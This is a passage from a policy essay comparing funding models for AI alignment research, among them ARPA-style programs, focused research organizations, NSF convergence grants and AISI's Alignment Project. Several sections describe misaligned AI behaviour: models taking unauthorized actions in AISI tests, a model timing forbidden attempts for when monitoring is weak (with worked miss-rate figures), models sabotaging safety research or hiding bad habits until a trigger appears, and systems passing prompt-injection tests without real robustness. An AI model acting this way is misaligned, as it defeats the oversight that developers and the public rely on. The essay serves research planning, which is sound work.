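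The workshop participants could not agree on one definition of safety. Some defined it by what a system does, such as keeping a drone away from the ceiling. Others emphasized resistance to attackers, which SLES had excluded, or people's ability to understand a system's reasoning and limits. They agreed that context matters, since a robot that spills water does less harm in a laboratory than in the home of someone who needs care. They also thought moral concerns should be central to safety analysis but received too little study.

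As a remedy, they proposed a program that would unite researchers in human-AI interaction, machine-learning theory, large AI models and formal methods. It would be broader than SLES, and the human-AI interaction researchers could study what guarantees people want. But all four fields are mostly within computer science, and none specializes in combining conflicting preferences or deciding who has the authority to set a limit.

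The workshop report concentrates on future research and does not assess the projects' results. An assessment would have been premature, because the first awards were little more than a year old and the second round had barely begun. A later assessment of whether the program brought fields together could look for joint work between people who had not collaborated before, or for methods from one field that researchers in another adopted. These would be better evidence than a count of papers, which control theorists and machine-learning researchers can publish separately.

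So far, SLES looks more like a successful effort to bring computer scientists and engineers into safety research than an example of convergence. That is still a good use of public grants. The workshop report argues that companies give safety a lower priority because it is hard to make money from. But NSF has now archived the call, and a team that wants to include the people SLES left out would do better to apply to the GCR competition that closes in February 2027.

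## Which alignment problems each model suits

A team with an alignment problem that spans disciplines can look for an agency with a program manager, found a focused research organization or apply for a convergence grant. These options differ in who has final authority over the problem, the staff, the stopping point and the result.

| Case | Who chooses the problem | Who chooses the people | Who can stop the work | Who owns the result |
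|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA | Program manager, with the leadership's approval | Program manager, sometimes with office leaders' approval | Program manager, at a milestone or earlier | Depends on the contract |
| ARPA-E | Program director, with the leadership's approval | Program director recommends; the agency's director nearly always agrees | The agency, on the program director's recommendation | Mostly the funded teams, which can patent it |
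| Safeguarded AI | Programme Director | Programme Director | Programme Director and ARIA's leaders | Everyone, for the open-source tools; each team, for its applications |
| FROs | Founders, with a funder's agreement | Founders, who hire the staff | Funders and the board; otherwise the work ends as planned | Usually the public, through open tools and data |
| X-Labs | NSF sets the topic, the team the project | The team's leaders | NSF, at the end of each phase | The team |
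| Growing Convergence Research | Applicants | Applicants form teams; NSF selects among them | NSF, after a panel review in the second year | Researchers and their institutions |

The models also differ in how easily money can move between disciplines once work has started. If a verification team turns out to need an interface designer, a DARPA manager can pay for one from the program's budget, and the head of an FRO can hire one. A convergence team would usually have to take the money from one of its research groups, whose leader has students to support.

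Azoulay and colleagues sort research funders by who comes up with the ideas and who controls the work. An ARPA agency sets the direction and keeps control. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute leaves both to the researchers, and Growing Convergence Research comes close to this. Venture capitalists wait for other people's ideas and then get involved in the work, much as Convergent Research does with its FROs. Other funders, including the Gates Foundation, set a theme and let researchers explore it freely. NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program worked roughly this way. Some alignment problems suit this approach better than any of the three models.

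### Conditions for each model

Azoulay and colleagues give three conditions for using the ARPA model. One is that the work must serve a clear mission that breaks down into measurable goals, because otherwise a manager cannot track progress. ARPA-E's target of $100 per kilowatt-hour for storing electricity meets this condition. The US government's BRAIN Initiative, which aims to revolutionize understanding of the human brain, probably doesn't, since nobody can measure how well scientists understand it.

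The technology must also be young. As research effort accumulates, a technology's performance tends to follow an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. The ARPA model works best near the start of the curve, when the technology exists but few people have explored it. It doesn't suit pure basic research, which comes earlier, or improvements to an established product, which come later.

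Finally, something must obstruct the path from research to use. The drug industry has a well-established path, in which a start-up takes a drug through early trials and a larger company then buys it. Energy inventors, by contrast, need a lot of money for demonstration plants and have to compete with established suppliers as soon as they start selling.

Alignment research has no customer equivalent to the armed forces. The economist David Mowery told Congress in 2006 that having a single customer was essential to DARPA's success. Azoulay and colleagues think the clear mission matters more, because the armed forces now buy only a small share of the computers and chips they depend on. If they are right, the lack of a single customer makes transition harder for an alignment program but does not rule out such a program.

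An FRO needs a product specified in advance, while a convergence grant needs only a specific problem and a team willing to define it together.

Alignment as a whole does not meet the condition about measurable goals. Measuring whether an AI system pursues what people would endorse is at least as hard as measuring how well we understand the brain. Some narrower alignment problems are more promising.

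### Failures among interacting AI agents

AI agents that each work properly can fail as a group. For example, 100 shops might use agents to order stock from the same wholesaler. Each shop needs 10 boxes a week, and the wholesaler normally delivers all 1,000. One week it can deliver only 900, so every agent orders 20 boxes the next week to be safe. The wholesaler now has orders for 2,000 boxes and fills half of each, which prompts the agents to order still more. A developer testing a single agent would not find this fault.

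A program manager could turn the problem into a measurable goal, such as having 100 agents from at least five developers bring their total orders back to within 10% of real demand after a shortage, even if a red team controls five of the agents. The technology is young, and an obstacle to a commercial solution is that each developer is responsible for its own agent and nobody is responsible for the market. The work would need economists, security researchers, machine-learning researchers and computer-networking experts, most of whom have no reason to meet.

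The ARPA model suits this problem best. Scaling Trust already applies the model to agents that make deals, and ARIA was still offering funding through the program in autumn 2026. The wholesaler example is another reason for Scaling Trust's Arena to measure harm to the market as a whole.

An FRO would be premature because its founders would have to decide which failures to simulate before anyone knew which ones mattered. Once a program had identified those failures, an FRO could turn the best test environment into software that any developer could run.

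### Whose preferences a specification reflects

Suppose a town wants to limit how long an AI controller can cut off a home's electricity during a shortage. Of 100 residents, 20 want a limit of 30 minutes, 35 want two hours and 45 want four hours. The town could defend any of three rules for choosing the limit, and each produces a different specification. Choosing the most popular limit gives four hours, and choosing the median gives two. If the 20 residents who want 30 minutes rely on medical equipment, the town could give them a veto, which would set the limit at 30 minutes.

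Experiments could show whether residents understand each rule and still support its result six months later, but not which rule is right. To set a go/no-go milestone, a manager would first have to choose a standard of success. That would settle much of the question before the research began, and it would leave one official on a three-year contract making a choice about other people's risks.

Some parts of the problem are easier to measure. ARIA wants tools that help people express requirements they know only from experience, or that are spread among several people. A team could ask grid engineers to describe safe operation with and without such a tool, and count the known hazards each description left out. Theorists can also prove that a method of combining preferences has certain properties, but people may still disagree about which properties matter.

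A convergence grant therefore suits the central problem best. In two years, a team of social choice theorists, psychologists, lawyers and verification researchers could try several rules with the same residents and controller. They would learn which rules residents accept and which produce specifications a verifier can use. If one rule met both conditions, an FRO could build open software for it.

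### Between alignment and security teams

In July 2026, AI models took unauthorized actions during cybersecurity tests at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examine why one of the models, made by Anthropic, behaved as it did. They stress that alignment is only one safeguard. Other work at the institute covered test security, monitoring, and sandboxes, which are environments that limit what a model can access.

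Dividing the work this way is reasonable, but a failure like this happens because the model attempts actions it shouldn't and the surrounding system lets them succeed. If one team measures what the model attempts and another measures what the system allows, neither may notice how the two interact.

A model might attempt something forbidden in 2% of its tasks, and a monitor might miss 5% of those attempts. If attempts and misses are independent, forbidden actions succeed in 0.1% of tasks. But a capable model might make its attempts mainly when it notices that monitoring is weak. If the monitor then misses half of them, forbidden actions succeed in 1% of tasks, ten times as many. The alignment team would still measure a 2% rate of attempts, and the security team would still measure a 5% rate of misses if it used its standard set of attacks.

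A program could set a target for the combined rate and hire a red team to test it. Software security is a mature field, but securing agents that act with a user's permissions is much newer. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends frameworks for those permissions and formal verification of security properties.

This work is easier to put into use than work on interacting agents, because a large AI company employs both kinds of team and has good reason to prevent embarrassing failures. The company could start by making one person responsible for the combined rate. Public funding makes more sense for tests that several companies can share and for results that a company might prefer not to publish.

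The ARPA model suits that narrower purpose well, and HACMS, in which a red team attacked the builders' systems, is a good precedent. The case for an FRO is weaker because companies already see a market. The disclosures in *AI Security Priorities* name two firms, Irregular and Watertight AI, whose businesses could benefit from its recommendations.

### Whether good behaviour in tests will last

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants in a simulated AI company. It also tested whether the models could distinguish records of real use at the institute from records of ordinary tasks run through the testing software. All the models did about as well as chance. This mildly encouraging result suggests that the software itself does not reveal a test, but a model might still recognize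 a sabotage scenario as artificial.

Souly and colleagues warn that their tests could miss a model with a real tendency to sabotage, because it might act only when very confident of escaping detection, or wait for some other trigger. They also tested a limited set of scenarios.

More tests of the same kind would not solve this. If a model behaves well in 3,000 independent tests, a statistician can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 similar situations. A model that handles ten million tasks a day could still misbehave nearly 10,000 times. If it misbehaves only in response to a signal that never appears in the tests, the 3,000 good results put no limit on the risk.

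The problem fails the condition about measurable goals because success depends on models' future behaviour in untested situations. As a substitute, researchers can train models to have hidden bad habits and count how many a detection method finds. But a method that finds planted habits might still miss those that develop during ordinary training, and a go/no-go milestone based on planted habits would push every team towards the easier problem of finding those.

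Here a funder would do better to start by setting a theme and giving modest grants to several groups with competing ideas than to start with a program manager or an FRO. The groups would include statisticians and psychologists as well as machine-learning researchers, and a convergence grant could support one of the groups. If researchers later agreed on which hidden habits were realistic, an FRO could build a shared library of models with those habits.

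### Milestones that teams can meet without solving the problem

Martin Marietta met DARPA's benchmarks for a self-driving vehicle without developing the technology DARPA wanted. The same thing can happen at two levels in alignment. A research team may meet its milestone without solving the problem behind it, and the AI system it trains may learn to pass the milestone's test without gaining the property the test is meant to measure.

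*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a study of how people and AI models judge safety research, gives an example of a problem that might lead to new work. A developer's system scores well in tests of resistance to prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that an AI reads). Once the system is in use, attacks unlike any in the tests get through.

One remedy is to have an independent team write the final test after the researchers have finished. A funder could also hold back part of the money until someone outside the project has used the method for several months.

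Payment rules affect which milestones teams choose. UK AISI's Challenge Fund, which offers up to £200,000 per project, normally pays monthly in arrears after a team reports on its milestones, according to AISI's *Grants*. This protects public money, but it gives teams a reason to propose milestones they are sure to reach.

### Programs that outlast their assumptions

In METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate the length of tasks that AI models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. On METR's largely software-based tasks, this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow 32-fold in the 18 months that an ARPA-E program director can spend designing a program, and about a thousandfold during a three-year project.

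The trend may slow, and progress on software is weak evidence of how fast a town can agree on a specification. But a program designed around what AI cannot do will often be out of date before the first team starts. The update also finds that capabilities are getting harder to measure, so the program's manager may not notice the change in time.

A manager could list the program's main forecasts at launch, state what evidence would show that each was wrong, and check them every quarter. The agency would also have to leave some money uncommitted so that the manager could act on the results. ARIA could move £18 million within Safeguarded AI because it had not yet promised the money to a team.

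Shorter projects also help, but only for some kinds of work. ARIA's cybersecurity teams can choose a new target every eight weeks, but chip designers cannot manufacture a new module that often, and residents would soon tire of deliberating so frequently.

### Experts who disagree about good research

The ARPA model relies on one manager's judgment, so it matters whether experienced people agree about which safety research is worth doing. Baig and colleagues asked ten researchers, with six months to four years of experience in AI safety, to score 135 proposals written by an AI model, with four researchers scoring each proposal. When they worked alone, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, slightly more than the 50% expected by chance.

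The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. After discussion, people from outside the pair agreed 68% of the time with judgments a researcher felt strongly confident about, but agreement across all judgments was only 49%. Discussion therefore seems to have helped mainly by showing researchers which of their opinions deserved confidence. For the final set of 92 comparisons, Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgments with a clear gap between the scores, and estimated agreement at 77%.

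In recordings of the discussions, 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about the evidence, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. Another 21% came from giving different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success, and 17% from someone misreading the proposal.

These results weaken the case for trusting one manager, since another with similar experience might choose very different projects. They weaken the case for peer review at least as much, since an agency would average the scores of people who barely agree. The study's conditions were also difficult, because researchers had about six minutes per proposal before the discussion and sometimes judged work outside their speciality, whereas a DARPA manager may study a subject for a year. Ten people are also too few to represent the field.

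An agency could appoint two managers from different backgrounds and have them score proposals separately, discuss their differences and record how confident they are. They could fund a small experiment if they disagreed about whether a technique would work. An experiment wouldn't settle a disagreement about what was important, so in that case they could divide the money between the two priorities. Keeping their original scores would let the agency check later whose judgment had been better.

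### Companies that control the models

AI companies would have to adopt many of the results of alignment research, and they also decide which outsiders can study their best models. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR a high level of access so it could judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers.

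That may be a good reason, but readers cannot fully check conclusions without seeing the evidence. A manager who depended on similar access would have trouble running a program in which teams build on one another's results.

Researchers can avoid some of this dependence by using open-weight models, which anyone can download. Thinking Machines, an AI company that releases such models, offers up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on them (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). Public supercomputers also help. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) credits Isambard, a supercomputer in Bristol, with making the project's heavy computing possible. Neither resource lets researchers examine a company's unreleased models.

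A manager could borrow Tony Tether's idea of a budget wedge, an armed service's promise to keep funding a successful DARPA project. Before the program started, at least one AI company would agree in writing to provide access, allow publication and try the method in a product if it met an agreed standard. If companies refused, the manager would know about the problem before spending the money.

### AI agents as researchers

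If AI agents can do alignment research, a funder may not need to assemble large teams. In an April 2026 study, Anthropic gave nine agents the well-defined task of training an AI model without correct answers to perform as well as one trained with them. In 800 total hours of research, the agents closed 97% of the performance gap between the two, at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tried a wider range of problems in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Their agents looked for ways to reduce ten failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%. The agents improved their methods through repeated testing, so the comparison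 reflects persistence as well as the quality of the ideas. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had not seen and on models more than four times larger.

Public benchmarks already existed for all ten failures. AI models are much weaker when someone first has to decide what is worth doing. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI research proposals with later human papers in the same fields. In blind comparisons, experts thought the AI proposals fell furthest behind the papers in their chances of success. Proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst, so the models were probably not finding good ideas that people had overlooked.

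Agents therefore reduce the need for engineers more than the need for people who can define a problem. At the hourly cost of Anthropic's April experiment, 800 hours of work by agents would take 12% of the $150,000 a year that one group on a convergence team might receive. Such a team could now build a prototype that once required an FRO.

FROs keep their advantage when the work involves physical equipment, long-term maintenance or thousands of judgments by people who must apply the same standard. Program managers are still useful for connecting researchers and changing direction, though their teams may become smaller, as in ARIA's cybersecurity projects.

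### The Alignment Project

AISI's Alignment Project invites researchers from many disciplines to propose their own work. It began in July 2025 with just over £15 million, and in February 2026 AISI announced its first 60 awards and a total budget of £27 million. That averages £450,000 per project if the 60 projects receive all of it. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* gives the range per project as £50,000 to £1 million. Teams can also get computing credits and advice from one of the institute's researchers.

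UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals. About 7% of all applicants succeeded, including more than half of those shortlisted.

UK AISI leaves the projects to the researchers but sets the direction. *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* says the institute deliberately concentrated on areas it thinks AI safety researchers underrate. According to UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*, the call is for research on how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try, and how to design systems that do not try. It therefore covers both alignment and security.

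The awards reach well beyond computer science. Economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying mechanism design, the study of how rules and incentives affect behaviour, to the control of AI. They are asking, among other things, what an AI system should remember and deliberately forget. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model the training will produce. NSF's safety program did not attract a similar range of disciplines in its first year.

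The Alignment Project doesn't require anyone to combine the economists' results with the mathematicians'. This makes it well suited to finding out whether good behaviour will last, where competing ideas are an advantage, but less suited to the specification problem, where each discipline's work has to fit the others'.

AI companies are among the funders. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* also lists Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic as supporters. Their involvement may make them more likely to use the results, though it doesn't commit them to doing so. It also gives them an interest in which questions the project covers.

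It is too early to judge the research. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) acknowledges funding from both the Alignment Project and the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. AISI could learn more by checking in a few years which applicants are still working on alignment, among both the 60 it funded and the 41 it shortlisted but rejected.

Many researchers may leave the field if the funding stops. An economist who has spent two years learning about alignment, for example, will need somewhere to apply for a second grant. In February 2026 the government said a second round would open that summer, but AISI later said it was unlikely to run a similar program that year. It still expects to offer other academic grants.
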